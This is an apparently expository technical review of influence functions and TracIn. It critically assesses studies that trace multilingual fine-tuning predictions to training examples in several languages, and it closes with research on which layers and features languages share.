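Here z is the training example, z′ is the test example, and θ̂ is the set of parameters at the end of training. L(z, θ̂) is the loss on z with those parameters, and ∇L is its gradient. The raised T marks an inner product between the test gradient and what follows it. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter that describes the curvature of the loss. Each entry is the rate at which the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter changes. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the curvature.

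The formula starts from a model at a minimum of the average training loss, where the gradient is zero. Giving z a little extra weight, ε, changes the gradient at that point to ε∇L(z) and moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). With a single parameter, a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4, the minimum moves by −0.5ε. If the loss is flatter, with a curvature of 0.5, it moves by −4ε. The inner product of this movement with the test gradient gives the change in the test loss, which is ε times I(z, z′). Leaving z out of n training examples means setting ε to −1/n.

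A negative I therefore means that z helps. Many researchers flip the sign, as Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) do in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. With the sign flipped, removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

The derivation requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction, and neural networks rarely reach one in training. The Hessian is also very large. For the 270-million-parameter XLM-R model that Choenni and colleagues used, it would have about 73 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate the formula for models of this size.

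### TracIn

TracIn avoids both difficulties by tracking the test loss through training. If each step uses one training example, any change in the test loss during that step can be credited to that example. Garima and colleagues show that the credits for all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Translations of the same sentence each get credit for the steps they caused, so one translation does not mask another's influence.

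Measuring the test loss after every step is impractical, and the researcher would have to choose the test sentences before training. The first-order rule replaces the measurement with an estimate, η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′), and TracIn adds up these estimates over all the steps that used z. Since nobody keeps the parameters from every step, the practical version uses the checkpoints saved along the way:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

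The sum is over checkpoints, where θᵢ denotes the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate between the previous checkpoint and checkpoint i. The formula assumes that training visits every example once between checkpoints. Apart from the sign and the learning rate, each term is the influence function without the Hessian. A positive score means that training on z helped the prediction.

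The one-step estimate has been accurate in tests. In a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on one example per step and found that the two were nearly equal throughout.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call it unrealistic to assume that each training step uses one example and plain gradient descent. Choenni and colleagues trained with AdamW, which does not step along the gradient, but scored examples with plain gradients. This mismatch may not matter much. Ren and colleagues quote results from *LESS*, in which models trained on data selected with plain gradients averaged 49.7 on later tests, against 50.5 with a correction for Adam and 46.0 with random selection.

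Using checkpoints gives a looser approximation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. In the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

### Long gradients and cosine similarity

An inner product grows with the length of both gradients, so a training example with a very long gradient can score highly for almost any test example. Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (2, 1). A training example whose gradient is (1, 0.5), in exactly the same direction, scores 2.5. A mislabelled example whose gradient is (30, −40), in a very different direction, scores 20. For another test gradient, (1, 0), the two examples score 1 and 30.

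Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their lists because these have large gradients and turn up as strong influences on many test examples. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found in *RelatIF* that plain influence functions tend to pick atypical or misclassified examples that are otherwise unrelated to the test example. In multilingual data, a whole language can be the outlier. When Choenni and colleagues tried an influence method without normalisation, Korean ranked first suspiciously often.

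They therefore replaced the inner product with cosine similarity, left out the learning rate, and summed the cosines over the epochs (full passes through the training data). In the example above, the matching training example now scores 1 and 0.89 for the two test gradients, and the mislabelled one scores 0.18 and 0.6.

With the cosine, the score no longer estimates how much the test loss changed. A step on the mislabelled example would lower the first test loss eight times as much as a step on the matching one. If Korean examples have longer gradients because the model is worse at Korean, they do move the model more, and the cosine removes that difference. The cosine also gives every epoch equal weight, including late ones in which the gradients are tiny and training hardly changes the model.

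Some of the evidence for TracIn also does not apply to the version that Choenni and colleagues used, which relies on cosine similarity. Garima and colleagues validated TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in an image dataset and ranking the training examples by their influence on themselves. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, against less than 50% with the other methods. An example's influence on itself is the squared length of its gradient, added up over checkpoints. With cosine similarity, every example scores 1 on itself at each checkpoint, so all the examples tie and the ranking cannot pick out the wrong labels.

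Normalisation can also favour very short texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined the training sentences that ranked highest when a model recalled a fact and found that 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention in a short text more weight.

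### Retraining without the most influential examples

Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 10,000 examples per task, 2,000 in each of five languages. They traced 25 test examples per language, all of which the model had classified correctly. The top results look sensible. For a German XNLI item whose two sentences contradict each other about being sure of a reason, the second-ranked training example was the English pair "yeah i don't know why" and "I know why", and the third was its Russian translation. For a Spanish sentence pair about which river flows into which, the top two were Spanish pairs about other rivers and the third was a French one. The top-ranked pair scored 4.19. If the score is a sum over the five epochs that PAWS-X training took to converge, its maximum is 5, so the gradients of the test pair and the top-ranked training pair pointed in nearly the same direction throughout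 training.

Finding training examples that look relevant is weak evidence that the method works, since a search for similar words could find them too. Choenni and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing high-scoring examples and retraining the model. For PAWS-X, they removed the 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 examples with the highest scores and measured the probability that the retrained model gave to the correct answer. This probability fell, and the fall began to level off after 100 examples. The pattern was the same for XNLI. In PAWS-X, removing the examples with the most negative scores raised the probability, again with little further change after 100. They therefore limited their analysis of languages to the 100 examples with the highest scores and the 100 with the most negative scores.

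In XNLI, however, leaving out the 100 most negative examples did not clearly raise confidence. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the languages interfere with one another less in XNLI than in PAWS-X, and the scores offer some support for this. Average similarities between training and test examples were about 0.5 to 0.7 for most language pairs in XNLI and mostly between 0.15 and 0.33 in PAWS-X. The most negative scores were also closer to zero in the German XNLI item (−1.36 to −1.14) than in a Spanish PAWS-X item (−2.16 to −2.06). But the result would be equally expected if negative scores in XNLI did not identify harmful examples. A ceiling on confidence is an unlikely explanation, since it would have applied to PAWS-X as well.

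Choenni and colleagues report no comparison between their retraining check and leaving out 100 random examples. Removing a random 1% of the data would probably have little effect, but they note that the top examples often have the same label as the test example. Leaving out 100 paraphrases makes a model slightly less likely to predict "paraphrase", whatever the examples contain, so the right control would be random examples with the same label. The check also treats the top 100 as one group, so it cannot show whether the French examples in it mattered as much as the Spanish ones.

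### Older doubts about influence scores

Basu and colleagues measured how closely influence functions and actual retraining agreed in ranking training examples. On a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. On the 1.2 million pictures, it was below 0.15.

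Part of this criticism does not apply to TracIn, which uses no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum. Part of the poor agreement may come from the retraining, as the change of 0.679 suggests. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the reason for the fragility was still unclear. However, the estimates were usually worse for test examples with a moderate loss than for those with the highest loss. This is a concern for tracing languages because Choenni and colleagues traced only correctly classified examples, which tend to have low losses.

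Kocijan and Bowman (2020) tested whether influence scores can identify useful training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English model similar to XLM-R, on one collection of inference examples and scored each example by how much it influenced the loss on a second collection. Then they retrained on the best-ranked 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples, and on the worst-ranked. Both kinds of subset did much worse than random subsets of the same size, while examples from the middle of the ranking did about as well as random ones or slightly better. Kocijan and Bowman found no explanation. My best guess is that examples with extreme scores are unusual, and a dataset made only of those teaches the task badly.

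### Tests from 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues built a test in which they knew which training data mattered. They split a text collection into sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences without it. They trained one small GPT-2-type model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property, using up to 5.6 billion word pieces. They kept the test items that only the first model got right. For these items, a good attribution method should rank sentences with the property highest.

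On average the methods favoured training sentences with the tested property, but the share of such sentences in the top ten varied widely. At best, it was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other constructions, 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the remaining sentences were partly relevant, for example "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a keyword score used in search engines, found the reflexives perfectly. The methods' figures also come from a favourable set-up, which subtracts each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence. Choenni and colleagues did not use this contrast.

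Sindlinger and colleagues compared three attribution methods, and the one closest to TracIn, cosine similarity between gradients with no Hessian, performed worst. However, they computed it only on the final model, which Garima and colleagues had already warned can give noisy results. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work on fine-tuning in which leaving out the Hessian often made no difference. Their ranking may therefore underestimate how well TracIn works for studying fine-tuning.

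Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, include the random control that the language study lacks. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contain it and ranked the rest of a Wikipedia collection by influence. Retraining without the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the collection, lowered accuracy more than leaving out random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 points. Leaving out the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on another. Influence scores can therefore identify groups of examples that matter for a specific ability. Dai and colleagues normalised their scores, as Choenni and colleagues did, but unlike them kept an approximate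 Hessian.

The ranking of training examples depends a good deal on the method used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned generative models, with 1,000 documents for each. The rankings from gradient similarity and Hessian-based influence had a negligible correlation. Yet the scores from one could usually predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, with an accuracy above 75% for methods of the same family. This doesn't necessarily mean the rankings agree, because the predictor was fitted separately for each test example and could learn to reverse the order. Gradient methods also had almost no rank correlation with text-embedding methods, so they measure something other than similarity of meaning. Schoenegger and Roth caution that simpler classification tasks might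 give different results.

The translation-finding test by Ren and colleagues is the most directly relevant to languages. They ran it with their own formula and with other attribution methods, and on two more models. The pools held translations of 50 mathematics questions and 40 general-knowledge questions, the latter all on biology and medicine. The score is the share of the four top-ranked candidates that are translations of the question. Among these methods, *LESS*, which compares gradients in a small set of added parameters, is the most similar to TracIn. DataInf and HyperINF approximate the Hessian.

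| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths / medicine (%) | Qwen3-4B: maths / medicine (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: maths / medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.0 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| Similarity of final vectors | 8.5 / 12.5 | 15.0 / 13.1 | 37.0 / 47.5 |
| *LESS* | 14.0 / 46.9 | 14.0 / 18.8 | 35.5 / 31.9 |
| DataInf | 7.0 / 41.9 | 11.5 / 13.8 | 17.5 / 31.3 |
| HyperINF | 37.0 / 69.4 | 45.0 / 35.6 | 64.5 / 60.6 |
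| Ren and colleagues' formula | 60.0 / 62.5 | 74.5 / 52.5 | 93.0 / 62.5 |

Every method beat chance, but *LESS* missed more than half of the translations in every column, and more than 80% on Qwen3-4B. Using it to count translations among the influential examples would therefore give too low a count, by an amount that varies by model. The problem is probably smaller for an XLM-R classifier, because its labels are the same in every language.

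### Which claims about languages hold up

The claim that training examples in one language affect predictions in another is well supported. It requires only that some of the highly ranked examples from other languages influence the prediction, which the one-step estimates and the retraining checks make very likely.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Korean appeared to be the most influential language under one method but not under another, on the same data. The percentages are based on 25 test sentences per language, so a gap of a few points between French and German is weak evidence of a real difference. A large gap that appears across several tasks is stronger evidence.

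Claims that training examples harm a prediction are the least secure, since the retraining check supported negative scores in PAWS-X but not in XNLI. An experiment using modest compute could settle much of this by leaving out the top-ranked examples from one foreign language at a time and comparing the result with leaving out random examples of the same language and label. That experiment would still remove only 100 examples out of 10,000. Finding out whether adding or dropping all the data in a language changes accuracy requires comparing whole training runs.

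## What tracing found on paraphrase, inference and sentiment tasks

Choenni and colleagues traced correct predictions back to the fine-tuning data and counted how many of the most influential training examples were in each language. On translated data, about three quarters of these examples were in a language other than the test language. This count alone is not clear evidence of heavy sharing. The training data had five equally represented languages, so 80% of the examples would be in other languages if language made no difference to the model, or if the tracing method ranked examples at random.

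### Design of the experiment

Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned a separate XLM-R model on each of XNLI, PAWS-X and MARC, with 2,000 examples in each of five languages. English, French, German and Spanish were in all three training sets, with Russian added for XNLI, Korean for PAWS-X and Chinese for MARC.

They reduced every task to two labels. For XNLI, they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment". For MARC, they grouped one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive. The models reached 78% accuracy on XNLI, 83% on PAWS-X and 90% on MARC. For comparison, always answering "not entailment" would score about 67% on XNLI if the three original labels were equally common. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 56% on PAWS-X, since 44% of Yang and colleagues' development pairs are paraphrases.

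For each of the 25 correctly classified test items per language, Choenni and colleagues kept the 100 training examples with the highest TracIn scores and the 100 with the most negative. An earlier version of the paper, *How Influential is Multilingual Data?* (2023), reports that computing the scores took about 13 hours per language on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

In-language reliance is the share of the 100 highest-scoring training examples that are in the test language. The share expected by chance is 20%, because each language makes up a fifth of the training data. If a model kept its languages entirely separate, the share would be 100%.

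### One Spanish pair and its influences

One traced PAWS-X item is a pair of Spanish sentences about a person named Winarsky. One sentence lists Winarsky's memberships as IEEE, Phi Beta Kappa, ACM and Sigma Xi, and the other moves ACM to the front. The order does not change the meaning, so the pair is a paraphrase.

The three highest-scoring training examples are all in other languages. A German pair scores highest, at 2.30, and lists the languages someone speaks as Russian, Hindi and French in one sentence and French, Hindi and Russian in the other. The English and French versions of a pair that names a festival's sponsors in two different orders score 2.08 and 2.04. All three are paraphrases in which, as in the test item, reordering a list leaves the meaning intact.

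The three most negative scores, from −2.16 to −2.06, belong to pairs labelled "not a paraphrase". Two are the French and Korean versions of a pair about a man's family. In one sentence the man is Juan's son, and in the other Juan is his brother, so moving the names changes the meaning. A training step on this pair pushes the model towards answering "not a paraphrase" when names change places, which raises the loss on the Winarsky pair. Without such examples, though, the model could learn to call every reordering a paraphrase, so an example with a negative score for one prediction may still be useful for the task as a whole.

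The third negative example is a Spanish pair about the musicians on an album. Both sentences credit the same six people, so the label "not a paraphrase" is doubtful, although Choenni and colleagues describe the pair as another case where reordering changes the meaning. The conflict may come from a labelling error, and the example may do real harm.

The family pair also shows how rough the translated data can be. The Korean machine translation turned the man's sisters, Roberta and Christina, into "his father Roberta and Christina". The paper gives the French version the identifier of a Spanish example, so either the identifier is a misprint or the Spanish data contain some French.

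### How far each language relies on the others

The percentages below come from *Multilinguality and Multiculturalism* (Choenni, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The first number in each cell is in-language reliance for the original 25 test items. The second is from a repetition with 500 test items per language in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (Choenni, Shutova and Garrette, 2023), a follow-up on the parameters that languages share. The repetition used compressed gradients to save computing time, so both the compression and the larger sample can make the two numbers differ.

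| Test language | XNLI (%) | PAWS-X (%) | MARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23 / 23 | 24 / 23 | 34 / 33 |
| English | 27 / 25 | 28 / 30 | 33 / 28 |
| Spanish | 24 / 23 | 24 / 23 | 34 / 31 |
| French | 21 / 22 | 25 / 26 | 33 / 31 |
| Russian | 22 / 24 | – | – |
| Korean | – | 49 / 44 | – |
| Chinese | – | – | 77 / 77 |

On XNLI, in-language reliance was one to seven points above chance. Choenni and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that every language relies mostly on its own data. In the original sample, German, French and Russian items relied as much on English examples as on examples in their own language. In the repetition, each language relied most on its own data, by a margin of two to five points.

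PAWS-X gave similar results for the four European languages but not for Korean, which was at 49% in the original sample and 44% in the repetition. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the model may process Korean in relative isolation because it is the least similar to the other languages.

Reliance was about ten points higher on MARC than on the translated datasets for the European languages, and it was 77% for Chinese. This fits the expectation that translated data exaggerate sharing. However, the Chinese reviews are the ones skewed towards books, so a Chinese book review may have Chinese examples at the top of its list partly because they are about books. The 77% therefore probably overstates how isolated Chinese is.

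Tracing found little sign that related languages rely more on each other. Choenni and colleagues report that French and Spanish rely on each other most on both PAWS-X and MARC, but the share was 22% in each direction on both tasks, barely above chance. In the repetition on MARC, French items drew 20% of their top examples from Spanish, 19% from German and 18% from English. The two samples differed by up to three points on XNLI and up to eight on MARC, so a gap of two or three points between languages is too small to interpret.

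### Korean, English and negative influence

The next table has the full results for PAWS-X in the original sample. The first number in each cell is the training language's share of the 100 highest-scoring examples, and the second is its share of the 100 with the most negative scores.

| Test language | German (%) | English (%) | Spanish (%) | French (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 24 / 20 | 19 / 14 | 21 / 17 | 21 / 19 | 15 / 30 |
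| English | 22 / 21 | 28 / 19 | 21 / 20 | 19 / 17 | 11 / 23 |
| Spanish | 19 / 20 | 20 / 15 | 24 / 19 | 22 / 19 | 14 / 27 |
| French | 19 / 18 | 21 / 14 | 22 / 19 | 25 / 20 | 12 / 29 |
| Korean | 14 / 12 | 11 / 9 | 13 / 11 | 13 / 12 | 49 / 56 |

Korean contributed the most negative examples for every test language, including Korean itself. Repeating the experiment confirmed this result, which Choenni and colleagues see as a clear case of negative interference.

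That reading is doubtful for two reasons. First, the most negative examples usually have the opposite label to the test item, as in the Winarsky case, so they do not necessarily make the model worse. Second, if the model processed Korean in isolation, Korean gradients would be nearly perpendicular to those of the other languages, and Korean examples would be rare at both ends of the ranking. For the European test languages, they were rare only at the positive end.

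A simpler explanation is that Korean examples have lower scores overall. For the European test languages, Korean training examples scored 0.15 to 0.19 on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.34 for examples in other languages. Lower scores overall would put fewer Korean examples in the top 100 and more in the bottom 100. Translation quality might explain the lower scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that their translation system worked better on European languages than on Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and a mistranslated pair may no longer match its label.

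Korean examples still made up about 13% of the positive influences on the other languages. Only about 11% of these examples were entirely in Hangul, the Korean alphabet. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the rest were influential because they mix in words from other languages, but they do not report how common such mixing is in the Korean training data. If about nine in ten Korean training pairs contain names in Latin letters, a random sample would have a similar share of all-Hangul examples.

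English contributed the fewest negative examples on the translated datasets, averaging 17% on XNLI and 14% on PAWS-X, but the most on MARC, at 23%. Choenni and colleagues attribute the difference to "translationese", the tendency of translated text to keep features of the original language. All the XNLI and PAWS-X data was originally in English, so the versions in other languages would resemble English more than ordinary text in those languages does, and English examples would conflict with them less.

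The average scores over all 2,000 training examples in each language fit this explanation. English examples had the highest average for every test language in XNLI and for all but Korean in PAWS-X, while Spanish examples had the highest for every test language in MARC. Despite its high averages, English was not the main source of the top 100 examples. Choenni and colleagues infer that most training examples have little influence on any given prediction, so averages over all of them are a poor guide to the few that matter.

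With 500 items, the MARC half of the contrast did not hold up well. English contributed 20% of the negative examples, slightly less than German (21%) and much less than Chinese (27%). English remained the smallest negative contributor on both translated datasets, but translationese is only one possible cause. English is also the only language whose training pairs are free of machine translation errors, such as a father named Roberta. Training on careful human translations would show which explanation is right, because they would still resemble English but contain far fewer errors.

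### Reinforcing and complementary examples

Influential examples in other languages might repeat what the model learns from the test language or add something new. To find out, Choenni and colleagues counted how many of the foreign examples in a top 100 were translations of in-language examples in the same top 100. They call these translations reinforcing and the other foreign examples complementary.

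| Share of foreign examples that are translations | German | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, positive (%) | 60 | 59 | 58 | 62 | 60 | – |
| XNLI, negative (%) | 64 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 62 | – |
| PAWS-X, positive (%) | 43 | 46 | 44 | 45 | – | 31 |
| PAWS-X, negative (%) | 45 | 50 | 46 | 46 | – | 32 |

The near-chance reliance on test-language examples for XNLI does not come from a random ranking. About 24 of the top 100 examples for an XNLI item are in the test language. A foreign example picked at random from the 2,000 in its language would be a translation of one of those 24 only about 1% of the time. Among the foreign examples in the top 100, the share is around 60%, so the ranking clearly depends on content. If content alone decided the ranking, the top 100 would contain the same 20 examples in each of the five languages, and the share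 would be 100%. XNLI is closer to that pattern than PAWS-X is.

Choenni and colleagues conclude that the model benefits mainly from reinforcement on XNLI but picks up more complementary information on PAWS-X. They speculate that this is because inference depends on meaning, which translation preserves, while paraphrase detection needs some grammar, which differs between languages.

Part of the difference might come from how complementary examples are counted, though. PAWS-X contains many pairs that follow the same template, such as the French river pair that ranked third for a Spanish test pair. If its Spanish version missed the top 100, the French pair would count as complementary, even though it provides almost the same information as the Spanish river pairs ranked above it. The same rule would better test whether the information is new in a dataset with less repetition.

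Other evidence also suggests that content matters more than language on PAWS-X. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on all seven languages and checked how many versions of each test pair it classified correctly. It was right in all seven languages for 61.7% of the pairs and wrong in all seven for 1.6%. If its errors had been independent across languages, these figures would have been about 41% and practically 0%, given its accuracy in each language. Some of the pairs it always got wrong have incorrect labels, but too few to explain the gap.

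### Changes over the epochs

The results so far use scores summed over all epochs. When Choenni and colleagues ranked the examples separately for each epoch, in-language reliance began to fall after the second epoch on both XNLI and PAWS-X. They conclude that languages share more as fine-tuning progresses. In the follow-up, they report that in-language reliance had fallen to about 25% by the end of training on PAWS-X, except for Korean and English, where it stayed higher. They suggest that a model may first learn what it can from data in the test language, then use data in other languages.

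Noise could produce the same decline. As training drives the loss on a test item towards zero, the item's gradient shrinks, and its direction may become less reliable for identifying relevant training examples. Noisier rankings would move in-language reliance towards 20%, the level expected by chance, even if the model shared no more across languages than before. The share of translations in each epoch's top 100 could distinguish the two explanations, because only noise would lower it. Choenni and colleagues report that share only for the summed scores.

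A statistical test found significant differences between the rankings of every pair of epochs (p < 0.05). But the parameters change between epochs, so some difference in the scores is almost inevitable, and the test does not show whether sharing increased. The amount of sharing between individual pairs of languages also went up and down from epoch to epoch, which is consistent with noise.

### Leaving out a language or adding more of it

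Choenni and colleagues then retrained the PAWS-X model twice, once without Korean and once without Spanish. These models scored 74% and 81%, compared with 83% for the model trained on all five languages. The researchers do not say whether the two lower scores are for the missing language alone, so the size of each drop is hard to interpret.

The researchers expected the retrained model to replace the missing examples with translations or to keep using the same examples from the other languages, but it did little of either. In the model without Korean, only 5% of the most influential examples for Korean items were translations of previously influential Korean examples. Only 4% of the previously influential examples in other languages were influential again. Random selection from the remaining 8,000 examples would give about 2.5% and 1%. For Spanish, the observed figures were 14% and 13%.

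Choenni and colleagues describe this low overlap as surprising and conclude that sharing works differently when the test language is missing. They did not control for ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining on the same five languages with a different random seed would also change the ranking, perhaps by a lot, so the low overlap is weak evidence about zero-shot transfer. The finding that Korean now "benefits from multiple languages" is also weaker than it sounds, because this model had no Korean training data to rely on.

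In another experiment on PAWS-X, Choenni and colleagues added 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% more data in one language at a time. The model's reliance on data in the test language rose for every language, though not steadily for French and German. Even after the data in a language had doubled, more than half of its top 100 examples came from other languages, with Korean again the exception. They take this as a sign that the model shares across languages even when it has plenty of data in the test language.

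Much of the rise would happen by chance, because the share expected from random selection also rises. With 4,000 of 12,000 examples in one language, a random top 100 would contain 33% from that language and 67% from the others. The test language could therefore be strongly favored even when more than half of the top examples come from other languages. Reliance rose quickly for both English and Korean. Choenni and colleagues suggest that this happened for English because it dominated the pretraining data, but that cannot explain Korean, which did not. A single explanation for both languages would be more convincing.

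The experiment suggests that the model does not use other languages' data only because it lacks enough of its own. Doubling the examples from 2,000 to 4,000 did not end this reliance, though 4,000 is still small compared with the roughly 49,000 training pairs per language in PAWS-X.

### Limits of the study

The original results come from 125 test items per task. Repeating the analysis with 500 items per language largely confirmed the large findings, such as the isolation of Korean on PAWS-X, but several smaller ones changed. Choenni and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with missing or added languages on the larger sample.

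The tasks are simple and use the same labels in every language. Merging "neutral" with "contradiction" also means that XNLI pairs with either label train the model toward the same output. Choenni and colleagues expect less sharing on tasks such as text generation, where language-specific information matters more.

The XLM-R results also come from a single small encoder. In larger generative models, sharing seems to depend on size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found the ten most influential pretraining texts for each English query, then measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query. In a model with 810 million parameters, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. The XLM-R results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the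 much bigger models in use now, which may well share more across languages.

Predictions also depend on what a model learned before fine-tuning. XLM-R was pretrained on text in 100 languages, and Choenni and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to separate. Tracing pretraining data required too much computation for them, but newer methods make some of this tracing possible. For example, *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) splits a model's loss during multilingual pretraining into contributions from different training data and different parameters.

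The most important limit is that influence on a prediction is different from a gain in accuracy. Comparisons of whole training runs often find that joint fine-tuning helps. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B did at least as well when fine-tuned on worked reasoning in three languages as in one. But the size of the gain does not follow from the share of influence. The table below shows the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured for mBERT on PAWS-X alongside the in-language reliance that Choenni and colleagues found for XLM-R.

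| Language | Own data only (%) | All languages (%) | Gain (points) | In-language reliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.5 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 28 |
| French | 89.3 | 90.8 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Spanish | 89.0 | 90.7 | 1.7 | 24 |
| German | 85.3 | 89.2 | 3.9 | 24 |
| Korean | 79.9 | 83.9 | 4.0 | 49 |

Korean relied least on the other languages but gained the most from adding them. German gained almost as much, though it relied only half as much as Korean on data in its own language. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and Yang and colleagues used about 25 times as much data per language. Still, if reliance on other languages were a good measure of benefit, Korean should have been among the languages that gained least.

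The mismatch makes sense because in-language reliance measures the make-up of the top 100 examples, not how much those examples matter in total. Suppose a model treated all five language versions of each training example as interchangeable. In-language reliance would be 20%, the strongest sign of sharing the measure can give. Yet removing the four versions in other languages might not reduce accuracy, because the remaining version has the same content.

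The choice of test items adds to the problem. Joint fine-tuning corrects some errors that a model trained on one language makes, but it also introduces new ones. Choenni and colleagues traced only correct predictions and did not check which of them a single-language model would have missed. Their sample therefore mixes items the model got right only because of the other languages with items a single-language model would also get right, and it leaves out every error caused by interference.

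## Which parameters languages share

Tracing a prediction to training examples doesn't show where in the network languages share parameters. To find out, researchers damage or replace one part of a model and compare the effect across languages, or they record which internal units respond to which languages. These experiments fairly consistently show the most sharing in the middle layers. They give much weaker evidence on whether shared parts are why fine-tuning in one language changes the model's behavior in another.

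### Lower layers align, upper layers do the task

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, looked for the layers of mBERT on which zero-shot cross-lingual transfer depends. They replaced the pretrained weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the whole model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others. The model had to use the fine-tuning data to relearn whatever the two layers had contributed. The table shows how much scores changed when the fine-tuning language was English. Parsing means working out which word in a sentence depends on which.

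| Task | Tested in | Intact model | Layers 1–2 random | Layers 3–4 | Layers 5–6 | Layers 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | English | 89.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Parsing | Other languages | 53.2 | −15.8 | −6.5 | −3.4 | +1.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | English | 96.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Other languages | 79.4 | −8.9 | −2.5 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
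| Finding names | English | 83.3 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Finding names | Other languages | 64.2 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −0.1 |

Without its pretrained first two layers, the parser lost one point in English and almost 16 in the other languages. Losing the last two made little difference in any language. Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT works like two stacked networks, a lower one that gives sentences in different languages similar vectors and an upper one that uses those vectors to do the task in any language.

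Muller and colleagues tested whether the lower layers help with any text that differs from the fine-tuning data, or mainly with text in another language. They ran the English parser on English literature and on French translations of its English test sentences. Randomising the first two layers lowered the score by 0.9 points on the literature and 5.8 on the French, so it mostly hurt transfer to another language.

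For sentences translated between English and Russian, the similarity of their vectors rose to about 78% in the fifth of twelve layers, then fell. The pretrained model showed the same pattern, so fine-tuning had preserved an alignment that was already there. Transfer also worked better for languages with more similar vectors, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for tagging and 0.47 for finding names.

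In the layer experiment, the English fine-tuning data can repair the randomised layers for English but not for Russian or Hindi. Russian scores would therefore fall even if the first two layers processed each language's words separately. The experiment locates information that the other languages need, but only the similarity measurements are evidence that the languages share it.

### Shared features in generative models

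In larger models, researchers often study features instead of whole layers. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, they train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns.

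In a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model now several generations old, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They grouped 27 features that seemed to work across languages, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three computations, so the overlap was considerable but far from complete.

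They then tested the shared features by changing them. When they replaced the "antonym" features with the "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language of the prompt changed only the language of the answer. For the synonym test, they had to set the new features to about six times their natural strength, though the effect began at about four times.

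One study measured what share of the features active in a passage or its translation were active in both. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. English still had a special position, because the shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones.

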